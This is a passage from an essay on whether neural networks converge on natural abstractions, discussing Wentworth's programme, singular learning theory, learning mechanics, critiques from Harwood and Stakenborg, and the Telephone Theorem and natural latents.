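Sutton is also less opposed to a compact theory than he sounds, because he believes a few general methods can capture all this complexity. His view favours a short theory of how minds learn, but it gives no reason to expect a short theory of their contents, which he sees as endless.

### Facts without short explanations

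A fact may have no short explanation even when the environment fixes it and every observer agrees on it. An example came up in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Wentworth had asked why almost every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, consists of parts joined by lines, and whether anyone could prove that high-level descriptions generally take this form. A commenter suggested that the pattern arises because people can follow only a few interacting causes at a time, so they draw diagrams only where a few causes are enough.

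The commenter's example was methanol's freezing point of −98°C, which no readable diagram could explain to within two degrees. Chemists can measure it or run a molecular dynamics program, which calculates the forces between simulated molecules and moves them in tiny steps. The program is easy to understand and to draw as a flow chart, so textbooks explain only the program.

Another commenter replied that the task gets easier if the answer can be less precise. Rules of thumb and data on similar molecules might be enough to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −108°C, and the commenter would gladly read a textbook that did this. Similar molecules are only a rough guide, though, since ethanol, the next alcohol in the series, freezes at −114°C.

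Methanol's freezing point meets the conditions that make the gas example persuasive. It is a single number that summarises a vast number of molecules, it is useful to anyone who handles the liquid, and every competent chemist gets the same value. So even when everyone converges on a concept, there may be no shorter way to derive it than the full calculation. Some features of a trained network may follow from a few totals, as the pressure of a gas does, while others may be like the freezing point and appear only when someone trains the network.

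Wentworth replies to such worries that approximations are good enough if they never fail badly. A theory that predicted which concepts a network would form, but not their exact boundaries, would still save a lot of work. How much it saved would depend on whether the features people care about are coarse or fine. An engineer checking whether a network tracks temperature at all needs much less precision than one predicting how it will classify a borderline case.

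### Singular learning theory

A compact theory might instead describe the learner. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is the candidate Wentworth takes most seriously. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If every output in the data is 6 times its input, the data determine only the product of the weights. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (4, 1.5) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6.

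The theory measures how much freedom of this kind a solution has. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and apart from logarithmic factors it follows

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. If a model has d weights and the data determine each one separately, λ is d/2. For the two-weight network, λ is 1/2, the same as for a model with one weight. Twice λ therefore works as an effective number of parameters, which can be far smaller than the actual number.

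The coefficient matters because it affects which solution an ideal learner prefers. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights and gives each one credit according to how well it fits the data. After n examples, it favours the region of settings with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example in that region. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a rough solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. After 5,000 examples, the rough solution scores about 585 and the accurate one about 676, so the learner prefers the rough one. After 10,000, the scores are about 1,092 and 960, and the preference has reversed. Researchers who apply the theory to neural networks hope to explain training as a series of such switches.

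The two-weight network shows why Wentworth expects his mind-first research to need this theory or something like it. The data determined only the product of the weights, so the value of a alone is an accident of training, and reading meaning into it is a mistake. In 2023 he was unsure that researchers had found the right measure. The learning coefficient generalises the Bayesian information criterion, an older formula that penalises every model for its full number of weights. He considered the older formula a poor approximation, mainly when there are many weights. He noted that the newer theory is supposed to do better on large models, but said he had not worked with it enough to know.

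The learning coefficient λ measures how complicated a network's solution is, but not what the network has learned. A network trained on Roman history and one trained on chess could have the same λ. A theory that predicted λ perfectly would be compact and apply to every network, but it would not explain how structure in the environment appears inside the learner, which is what the grand theorem is supposed to explain.

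### Solutions that training cannot reach

The Bayesian learner is also impossible to build. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects on this basis that real training is local. The commenter puts biological evolution in the same class as the gradient descent that trains neural networks, and expects real minds to use local methods too, because such methods need far less computation.

How long a local learner takes to find a solution depends partly on whether the parts are useful before all of them are in place. The commenter estimates that a solution with 1,000 parts takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps if the parts are useless until all are in place, where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If the parts are useful in groups of at most 50, it takes around e^(50c) steps. For c = 0.1, these figures are roughly 10⁴³ and 150.

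The pieces need not be parts of the final solution in any simple sense. A network might learn two separate mechanisms of size 50 and later a mechanism of size 30 that joins them into one, taking about 2e^(50c) + e^(30c) steps. The estimate is informal, and the figures are only illustrative.

The commenter's example of an all-or-nothing problem is *subset parity*. Imagine 100 switches, of which an unknown ten matter. The correct answer is "odd" or "even", depending on how many of those ten are on. A learner that has found nine of the ten still does no better than a coin toss, because the state of the tenth can reverse every answer. It therefore gets no feedback that it is close, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches from 100. According to the commenter, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the size of the solution, so for most practical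 purposes it cannot learn the answer.

A different learner, a program that uses elimination as in school algebra, can solve this problem easily. It treats each example as an equation in which the ten relevant switches add up to an odd or even number, and it needs only slightly more than 100 examples if they contain no errors. Both learners have the same environment, data and correct answer, which takes one sentence to state, so whether a learner finds that answer depends on how it searches.

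Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can fairly reply that it doesn't cover parity, because it is about summaries that survive noise. Changing a single relevant switch reverses the parity, so even a little noise destroys it. The average of 100 thermometer readings survives noise, and it can also be learned gradually, since any ten of the readings give a decent estimate. Natural abstractions may tend to be ones that local learners can find. Nobody has shown this in general, though, and it is less plausible for concepts that become useful only in combination with others. A compact theory would need such a result to infer from the best summary which one a trained network contains.

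### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are trying to build a theory of realistic training directly. They want learning mechanics to make quantitative predictions from first principles, as physics does. One of their examples concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the error surface curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a network with a fixed step size η, computing each step from all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. In a direction with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Real networks stay near the limit because the overshooting pushes them towards flatter regions. The pattern appeared in three network designs trained on the same set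 of small images.

A compact theory of learning should produce results like this one. It is short and numerical, and it applies to networks that have learned quite different things, so it gives no information about their concepts. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

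*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to their paper, finds the applications weak. The main practical success is a method for tuning settings, such as the step size, on a small network and then using them on a large one. The reviewer argued that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with toy models, and reported hearing from engineers that the academic theory had not been useful for large language models. The reviewer also saw no hope of using learning mechanics to understand the algorithms that any particular network learns. That is a serious limit for anyone hoping to derive a network's contents, but it follows from the programme's choice of subject and does not mean the programme has failed.

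A commenter on the review took the weak connection with large models as a clue that most of the complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied by citing a 2016 finding that networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels. The same design and training method produce a network that can classify new images if the training labels are correct, but not if they are random. Any theory of why networks generalise must therefore refer to what they are asked to learn. The reviewer added that the learner matters too, since a rock doesn't generalise however much data it gets.

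Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. They report that networks often seem to learn from a small set of statistics in the data, but what these statistics are, and whether they differ between models or change during training, is on their list of open problems. If a few measurable statistics determined most of what a network learned, a theory of concepts could be compact rather than encyclopaedic. At present, nobody can reliably predict even a single summary number from the data and the network's design. For example, error falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computing power, but researchers have to train networks to measure the exponent.

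### Realism about rationality

The dispute over compact theories is older than large language models. In September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

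Ngo doubted this belief, mainly because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy. He also excluded theories that were simple only in principle, such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. AIXI can be written down briefly, but Ngo thought it was no more a simple theory of intelligence than physics is a simple theory of biology.

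Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, replied that the comparison with fitness was an argument for theory. Biologists cannot calculate a wild animal's fitness from first principles, but evolution explains why animals are as they are. Biologists have also built further theories on fitness, including one of why animals help their relatives. Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that researchers should want to discover its equivalent of evolution.

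Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that such a theory would be interesting but doubted that engineers could build on it. Complex technology depends on layers in which each layer can ignore the details of the one below. Someone who writes x + y in Python can forget how the processor adds numbers because the answer is practically always right. If each layer were only roughly right, the errors would soon make the whole system useless. Demski answered that security engineers gain confidence without a precise model of the attacker, by looking for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. So an imprecise theory of minds might support some guarantees about AI, but it would not be enough to predict a network's internal structure.

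Another critic of Ngo argued that a general theory should be simpler than a description of any one instance, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth. If so, the messiness of human brains would not rule out a simple theory of intelligence in general. A commenter objected that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better, citing the multiplication of two n × n matrices. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight with the textbook method, by about seven with a more complicated method, and by a little over five with a far more complicated one. The critic replied that the simple method is good enough for anyone who doesn't insist on the best speed.

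That reply works for whether intelligence is possible in principle, but it is weaker for what is inside real minds, because they evolve or train under pressure to be efficient. The fast methods and the textbook method give the same answers but calculate quite different things along the way. Similarly, two minds could share every concept and use it equally well while having little internal machinery in common. A theory derived from the environment would then predict their answers but not their structure, so step 4 of the inference could fail even if convergence held completely.

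One defender of simple theories compared the debate to early astronomy. Some people believed that the planets moved in circles because circles are simple, and others believed that nature was too messy for any exact rule. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors found the real laws. Ngo replied that planets suited this approach unusually well, whereas people studying why start-ups succeed learn more from experience and experiment. A theorist in that field could spend years refining elegant equations based on bad simplifications. Both accounts are accurate about their own fields, so the disagreement is about whether the study of minds is more like astronomy or the study of start-ups.

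Ngo has since come to hold a view very close to the one he criticised. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Building AI without a theory

Engineers have built very capable AI systems without settling any of this. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. This is good evidence that people can build a system that has concepts without a theory of concepts, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

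The success of deep learning also counts against one of Wentworth's reasons for doing theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that engineering typically works well in exactly those fields where the theoretical foundations are already solid, and that brute-force trial and error usually doesn't work well without them. Deep learning looks like a large exception. Wentworth could answer that he wants to read and redirect what a system has learned, which is harder than making it perform well, and that trial and error has been less successful there. Even so, his generalisation is at best an unreliable guide to AI.

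The same success is weak evidence about whether a compact theory exists, because trial and error can succeed whether or not there is a simple theory to find. People built steam engines before thermodynamics and fired cannons before Newton's mechanics, and in both cases a short theory followed. But these examples are selective, because histories of science pay less attention to crafts that never acquired such a theory.

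The steam engine also shows that a successful compact theory might reveal little about the inside of a particular machine. According to thermodynamics, a heat engine can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat it takes in into work, where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. For an engine running between boiling water and a room at 27°C, the limit is about 20%. The formula applies to every heat engine, including ones not yet designed, but an engineer cannot use it to work out where the valves are in a particular engine.

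## The case that abstractions depend on the observer and the data

Other critics argue that how good a summary is depends on the observer's senses, needs and computing power as well as on the environment, so a theory that starts from the environment alone is incomplete.

### Senses, constraints and goals

Alfred Harwood (2024) argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two systems share abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are alike. He looked for a pair of systems with different abstractions that defenders of the hypothesis would accept as a refutation, but each time he could guess how they would excuse the difference. If one robot has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue", and defenders would blame the camera. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would still have no concept of Bulgaria,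 and they would blame its tiny brain. With exemptions for different senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Harwood isolated the effect of goals with a small game played on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for every black square in the central four-by-four block and every white square on the rim. Both see the whole board, have the same moves and must use short programs. A's program has to check which half a square is in, while B's has to check whether it is in the central block.

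Neither player's summary helps the other. Four in nine squares are central, both on the whole board (16 of 36) and in each half (8 of 18). Knowing which half a square is in therefore gives no information about whether it is central. A board that is perfect for A earns B 18 points out of 36, the average for a board coloured at random.

Computing power matters too. A player with more memory could do without either summary and store a separate instruction for each combination of square and colour. That would take 72 instructions, compared with four in A's short program.

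However, the game lacks what makes the gas example work. The board changes only when a player acts, and no noise destroys the details, so the environment gives no reason to group the squares one way rather than another. A commenter similarly argued that "top half" and "centre" belong to the scoring rules, not the board. The commenter added that if both players shared a board, A would need B's concepts as well as its own to predict B's moves. This happens in the real world whenever one agent's goals affect another. But Harwood had already noted that people needed years of deliberate study to understand the dances honeybees use to tell each other where flowers are, and he thought it misleading to call that natural convergence.

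### The cost of doing without shared abstractions

The most detailed reply to Harwood defended a narrower claim. Two systems need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but their senses and goals can differ if both are capable of a wide range of tasks. Human eyes can't detect infrared or radio waves, yet people discovered both and now use them. Another commenter mentioned deafblind people who follow speech by feeling the speaker's face. Less capable systems would use only some of the natural abstractions, and would share more of them if their senses or goals were similar. The defender said the claim would be refuted by highly capable, general-purpose systems that fail to converge when their constraints and goals differ.

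The defender expected convergence because a system that predicted correctly without natural abstractions, though possible in principle, might need exponentially more computation, for instance to simulate every particle, or exponentially more training data. The gas fits this description, since following a ball through 100 collisions in the earlier example would require knowing its initial direction to about 200 decimal places. Harwood's game doesn't fit, because a bigger board lengthens the list of instructions only in proportion to the number of squares. The argument therefore depends on how many real environments resemble the gas.

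Even if working without abstractions is very inefficient, more than one set of them may be efficient. Players A and B both have short, correct programs, and their concepts are unrelated. In an online exchange about the same problem, Wentworth answered that capable agents often find out late what they need. A player that learns only halfway through the game which scoring rule applies should keep track of both divisions, which together split the board into four regions. But this works only if the range of possible goals is limited. There are 2³⁶ ways to colour the board, about 69 billion, and if any of them might be the target, the player has to keep track of every square.

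Real goals probably are limited in this way, at least for agents that plan far ahead. One of Harwood's commenters suggested that a few factors determine most long-term conditions, and that any agent with long-term goals would want to control them. This argument is plausible for resources such as energy, which is useful for almost any purpose. It gives less reason to expect agreement on finer distinctions, such as where a hill ends and a mountain begins.

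In the same exchange, Wentworth accepted that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect. The three totals summarise a gas for people because human instruments can't measure every molecule precisely enough to do better. He expects capable agents to build new instruments and so end up tracking much the same things. Neither he nor his critic could say how much the agents' abstractions would still differ.

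### Naturalness in degrees

The defender who answered Harwood thinks natural abstractions form a discrete set, with gaps between them. Others think naturalness comes in degrees. *Reply To*, an online response to the complaint that there are too many natural abstractions, proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured across the learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. In symbols, the naturalness of a concept c would be something like

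N(c) = Σ wₐ pₐ(c)

where pₐ(c) is how strongly algorithm a favours the concept and wₐ is the weight given to that algorithm.

The choice of weights can change which concept ranks as more natural. Suppose one kind of learner favours concept A with strength 0.9 and concept B with strength 0.5, while a second kind favours A with strength 0.2 and B with strength 0.7. If both kinds get equal weight, B is more natural, with a weighted average of 0.60 against 0.55 for A. If the first kind gets 70% of the weight, A is more natural, with 0.69 against 0.56.

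A compact theory could survive this, since Shepard's law of generalisation predicts probabilities and still fits on one line. But the score N(c) is defined by what learners do, so researchers have to survey learners before they can calculate it, and a compact theory is supposed to save them that work. The score would be useful for prediction only if they could calculate it from the environment and a few facts about the learner, such as its memory and the range of its senses.

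Alex Altair, who discussed the problem with Harwood, suggested that small changes to a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts might require an exponentially large change in goals. Harwood thought the idea was promising but knew of no work on it. He also suggested that defenders could make the weaker claim that an objective set of abstractions exists, without claiming that most systems use it. They would then need a separate proof that systems must use those abstractions to achieve their goals.

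Even a successful graded theory would not solve the problem that Chan, Lang and Jenner raised with their rotating gear example. Two minds could have slightly different concepts of "tree", and a researcher who found one of these concepts in a network could not be sure which one it was.

### Coarse-graining in thermodynamics

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg (2026) draws on the philosophy of physics to argue against the hypothesis. She agrees that today's neural networks converge, but denies that this shows they have found the objective structure of the world. The first of the essay's four arguments concerns the gas itself.

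In thermodynamics, the entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit what the observer has measured. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of arrangements is infinite. Physicists therefore divide the space of possible arrangements into small cells and count the cells, a procedure called coarse-graining. Stakenborg argues that the physics doesn't determine how to draw the cells, so the large-scale description depends on a human choice.

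The size of the cells turns out to matter very little. If the arrangements that fit the measurements fill a volume Γ and each cell has volume v, the entropy is

S = k ln(Γ/v) = k ln Γ − k ln v

where k is a constant. A different cell size shifts every entropy by the same amount and leaves the difference between any two states unchanged.

What the observer measures matters much more. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagined that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that one dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. A box holds one mole of each kind on either side of a partition, which is then removed. An experimenter without whifnium can detect no change, and correctly calculates that the entropy has stayed the same. An experimenter with whifnium can tell the gases apart, and correctly calculates that the entropy has risen by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per degree (R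 is the gas constant). With a whifnium barrier that lets only one kind of argon through, the second experimenter could have extracted up to 3,500 joules of work from the mixing at room temperature, enough to lift an adult about five metres. The atoms move identically in both accounts. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) similarly concludes that a system has many entropies, and that the resolution of the experiment determines how to count its states.

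The two observers here clearly need different summaries of the same system. This weakens Wentworth's example only a little, because his summary consists of energy, particle number and volume, not entropy. The two experimenters agree on the energy and the volume, but the second needs two particle counts instead of one. The new way of interacting with the gas therefore adds an entry to the summary without changing the rest. Jaynes also limited the experimenter's freedom to choose variables. A set of variables works only if experiments reveal reproducible relationships among them, such as the law that connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and experimenters cannot decide which sets meet that condition.

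Te Vrugt (2021) notes that coarse-grained theories are also very successful at predicting how systems approach equilibrium, and takes this as a sign that coarse-graining has value despite the philosophical objections. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, defends using coarse-graining to construct equations for irreversible processes, even though the fundamental laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time.

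Stakenborg also points out that temperature is not a single microscopic property, since a box of light has a temperature just as a box of molecules does. But that is a difference between two systems, not between two observers. In both systems, temperature is the rate at which energy rises with entropy when volume and contents are otherwise held fixed. This short definition corresponds to very different microscopic properties in the two cases, and a compact theory of concepts would need rules of this kind.

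### Scale and measurement

Stakenborg's second argument is that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and these theories don't blend smoothly into one another. Einstein's theory of gravity is supposed to turn into Newton's as the speed of light becomes infinite. But at any finite speed of light, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which events happen at the same time, while at infinite speed they always agree. Mathematicians call such a limit *singular* because something changes abruptly when the limit is reached. Stakenborg concludes that learners trained at different scales may acquire concepts that don't fit together, and that pooling their data might produce another patchwork.

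One of the essay's own examples shows how a theory can deal with this. Sunlight passing through ripples forms bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness at these lines, while wave optics predicts a finite peak with fine stripes beside it. For the simplest kind of line, the peak brightness is proportional to λ^(−1/3) and the width of the stripes to λ^(2/3), where λ is the wavelength. Making the wavelength 1,000 times shorter makes the peak ten times brighter and the stripes 100 times narrower. The limit of zero wavelength is singular, but two short formulas that include scale as a variable describe how the pattern approaches it.

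A theory of concepts could treat scale in the same way. Its user would specify the sizes and times over which a learner makes predictions, and the theory would return the right summaries. Wentworth's definition already requires something like this, since the best summary of a gas depends on how far ahead the observer is looking. Stakenborg objects that the renormalisation group, physicists' standard method for moving between scales, involves choices about which details to average over. A bad choice can hide the pattern, but different sensible choices lead to the same measurable predictions near a phase transition. Dependence on scale would rule out a compact theory only if each new scale needed its own principles. *Autonomy generalised* notes that scientists can describe one gas with thermodynamics, statistical mechanics, quantum mechanics or classical mechanics. That list is short, but biology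 and economics might make it much longer.

The third argument is that nobody observes the world without interacting with it. A thermometer, for instance, takes heat from the bath it measures. Stakenborg accepts that this hardly matters at everyday scales. A small thermometer that absorbs 20 joules from a 200-litre bath cools the water by about 0.00002°C. Stakenborg's more important point is that people design instruments around their own senses and theories. Cameras record roughly the colours that human eyes see, and physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle they had already predicted.

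Physicists used theory to decide where to look, but the theory could not make the particle appear. They have also used the collider to look for the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory many of them favoured, and have not found any. Different instruments often agree as well. A mercury thermometer and an infrared sensor interact with a bath in quite different ways and give the same temperature. So the argument shows that people choose which parts of the world to record, but not that observers create the structure they find. That choice matters a great deal for AI systems that learn from the records.

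### Shared human data

Stakenborg's fourth argument is the most relevant to neural networks. People photograph and write about the same things, the ones that interest them. A vision model and a language model might therefore form similar concepts of a car because both learned from human culture, not because the world must be divided that way. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable networks approach one shared statistical model of reality. On Stakenborg's view, that shared model reflects a human point of view rather than reality itself.

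Selection of this kind can create patterns that exist in the data but not in the world. Suppose half of all flowers are beautiful and half are rare, with no connection between the two, and people photograph every flower that is beautiful, rare or both. Half of the beautiful flowers in the photographs will be rare, but all of the plain ones will be, because nobody photographs plain, common flowers. Every network trained on the photographs could learn that plain flowers are rare. If they did, they would agree completely, but only because of which flowers people chose to photograph.

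Most of what a photograph contains does not come from people's choices about what to photograph. People photograph cats more often than moles, but they don't choose to put whiskers and tails on the same animal. Two networks often learn about a shared world through shared data, so the shared-data and shared-world explanations overlap. The shared-data explanation is simpler only for patterns that the selection of data could have produced.

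A reader of Stakenborg's essay reported experiments that gave each side some support. The reader trained networks on which things occur close together in time. When a network could memorise its texts, reaching 97% accuracy in training, nothing it had learned transferred to new ones. When there was too much text to memorise, training accuracy fell to about 43%, but the network learned concepts that also worked on novels it had never seen. This suggests that convergence depends on limited capacity as well as on the world. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, and the same approach worked on data about gene activity, which is not a product of human culture. The reader took both results as evidence that the world constrains what networks learn. The report is informal, though, and finding patterns in both novels and gene data doesn't show that two learners would find the same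 ones.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to animals. They borrow the biological term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. They argue that the differences between minds look like adaptations to different ways of life, rather than the random errors we should see if all minds were approaching one ideal model. They expect that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does.

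The examples from Bosch and colleagues count against a single best model for everyone, but less against Wentworth's version, in which different animals use different parts of one list of abstractions. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid object in the way, which sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal. They explain such cases by overlapping needs, while a defender of natural abstractions would explain them by the object itself. For a compact theory, the two explanations may lead to the same predictions, provided that a short description of an animal's senses and needs is enough to predict its concepts.

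### Equivalent theories and natural kinds

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two theories could agree on every possible observation and still disagree about what exists. If that can happen with scientific theories, it can also happen with the models inside two minds, and both models could predict accurately without sharing concepts.

Suppose two identical pendulums are joined by a weak spring. One observer tracks the angle of each pendulum, and another tracks the sum of the angles and the difference between them. For small swings they make exactly the same predictions, although they share no concepts. The second description is simpler for forecasting, because the sum and the difference each swing at a steady rate of their own, while the two angles keep affecting each other. But someone about to catch the left-hand pendulum needs its angle, so which description is more useful can depend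 on the observer's purpose as well as on the physics.

The disagreement between these observers is fairly harmless, because they can translate between their descriptions with simple arithmetic. A researcher who found the sum and difference inside a network could recover the angles. The hypothesis would face a much more serious problem if two models predicted equally well but could not be translated into each other. The main theorem about natural latents is meant to establish when translation is guaranteed.

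Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps separate concepts grounded in the world from those that rest on custom. Boyd described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Oaks have similar leaves and wood, and produce acorns, because they share ancestors, so someone who sorted trees by their leaves alone would find that the wood and acorns matched too. Souvenirs have no such mechanism. A seashell and a model of the Eiffel Tower are both souvenirs because of how people treat them, and a learner that knew everything about their chemistry would have no reason to group them. A language model learns both concepts easily, so its success with human text can't show which kind it has learned.

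### Telling the world from the data

Existing networks are poor evidence on this question because nearly all of them learned from human records. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that separating the effects of shared training data from those of shared world structure remains an open problem at scale. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that its results fit the shared-data explanation better for most of the models tested, but not decisively. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute part of the dispute to researchers using different measures of convergence.

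Changing the source of the data while keeping the world the same would give better evidence. Bosch and colleagues recommend training networks on a wider range of data, including smell and echolocation. A simulated world would allow more control, because researchers could choose what to record and would know which summaries its laws favour.

| Comparison | Expected result if the world fixes the concepts | Expected result if shared data fixes them |
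|---|---|---|
| One network learns from photographs, another from echoes recorded in the same places | Both divide the scene into the same solid objects | They agree much less than two networks trained on photographs |
| Two networks learn from one simulated world, with recordings selected by different rules | Their concepts match each other and the world's known summaries | Their concepts follow the selection rules |
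| Researchers replace human text with automatic measurements of plants and objects | "Oak" survives and "souvenir" disappears | Both disappear or change beyond recognition |

The comparisons would be fair only for concepts that both networks had enough information to learn. A network that can only smell may have no way to discover chairs, so its failure would not be evidence about whether "chair" is natural. Researchers would also have to vary the networks' design, because two networks of the same type might agree only because of their shared design.

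To test separately whether abstractions depend on goals, researchers could train a series of capable networks in the same environment, each with slightly different goals from the last. If natural abstractions are discrete, every network should draw its concepts from the same list. A concept might appear or disappear as the goals change, but its boundary should stay fixed. If the boundaries moved smoothly with the goals, a theory could still predict them, but it would need each network's goals as an input.

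## What has been proved about concepts fixed by the environment

Part of the dispute about shared concepts is mathematical. If an environment has certain properties, every accurate learner may include the same variable in its model, and a theorem could state exactly which properties those are. Wentworth and a few others have worked on such theorems since 2021. They have proved several results, although some early claims were too strong and one important proof failed.

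### The Telephone Theorem

In the game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and errors pile up along the way. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* models the physical world as a game of this kind. Heat from a toaster, for example, reaches a thermometer across the room only through the air in between. If we divide that air into nested layers, all the information about the toaster that reaches the tenth layer has already passed through the ninth.

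Let M₁ be the original message and M₂, M₃ and so on the later ones. They form a *Markov chain*, which means that once someone knows Mₙ, the earlier messages don't help to predict the later ones. Someone who receives Mₙ and wants to work out the original can do no better than the forecast

fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ)

Two messages that lead to the same forecast are interchangeable for this purpose. The same idea underlies the "causal states" of computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction. According to the Telephone Theorem, the difference between fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) shrinks to zero as n grows, so for large n, neighbouring layers give practically the same forecast.

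The proof uses the mutual information between M₁ and Mₙ. Passing a message on can't increase this quantity, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Beyond some layer, all the later losses put together come to less than any small amount ε we care to name. In a Markov chain, the loss between layer n and layer n+k equals

I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ)

which is how much the earlier message would still add for someone who already had the later one. When this is close to zero, the two messages give nearly the same forecast.

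By the same argument, information that travels far must be nearly conserved. If the original message contains ten bits, at most 1,000 layers can lose a hundredth of a bit or more. Information that gets through a million layers must therefore lose less than that at almost all of them.

If the message is a single "yes" or "no" and each player has a 10% chance of reversing it, less than 0.01 bits of information about the original remain after ten steps. If the players instead garble a longer message but never change its language, the last player learns whether the original was in French or English and almost nothing else.

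Information can also survive when no step conserves it perfectly. If the first player makes a mistake 10% of the time and each later player makes mistakes half as often as the one before, someone at the far end of an endless line would still be right about 83% of the time. The forecast changes at every step, but by less and less. So Wentworth's slogan, that information is completely lost unless it is perfectly conserved, is true only if "perfectly" refers to the limit.

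### The 2023 critique

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem for their 2023 review. They confirmed that the theorem was correct but thought that readers, and sometimes Wentworth, concluded too much from it. The theorem establishes that the forecast settles down, but it doesn't limit how many numbers the forecast depends on. For example, the theorem would still hold if a line of perfect players passed along a whole encyclopaedia.

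This matters because Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, which is the first step from shared abstractions to a compact theory. In reply to the review, he conceded that he had been overexcited. Examples from physics had led him to assume that conserved information would be low-dimensional in practice, which he now thought was arguably false in general. A gas does have only a few conserved quantities that matter, but that follows from the physics of gases, not from the theorem.

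The reviewers also objected that the theorem is about an infinite limit, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped out every trace of it in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said that finite distances were harder to handle than he had expected.

Another problem is that the results depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles lie on a line, either both to the left of a marker or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the fact appears twice. But one could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the fact then appears once.

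Wentworth answered that physics provides a preferred division because things mainly affect what is near them, so no animal's senses would mix five distant patches of space by default. One reviewer replied that it is reasonable to describe a group of particles by a midpoint and a set of distances. Locality probably rules out many strange descriptions, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

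Wentworth tried and failed to prove a more ambitious claim, that once an observer knows the right summary, the remaining details follow an *exponential-family* distribution, a mathematically convenient class that includes the bell curve and the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. A known theorem gives the claim some support. If a short summary captures all the information that many variables provide about a model's parameters, most of those variables must have distributions of this form. However, Wentworth's proof that the theorem applied to abstractions was wrong, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

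The theory was originally meant to make experiments possible, but by 2023 few had been done. Wentworth reported that attempts to calculate abstractions in Conway's Game of Life had basically failed. A similar attempt with an image-generating network had worked quite well, but he had not written up either experiment.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the endless chain with a small number of observables and proves results that allow for finite errors. It starts from Quine's problem of rival models that make identical predictions.

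Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be detailed measurements of two distant regions of a gas. But each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own latent variable, and the two variables may differ. Alice wants to know whether someone could always work out hers from Bob's.

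The answer depends on two conditions. The first is *mediation*. A latent variable L mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other once L is known:

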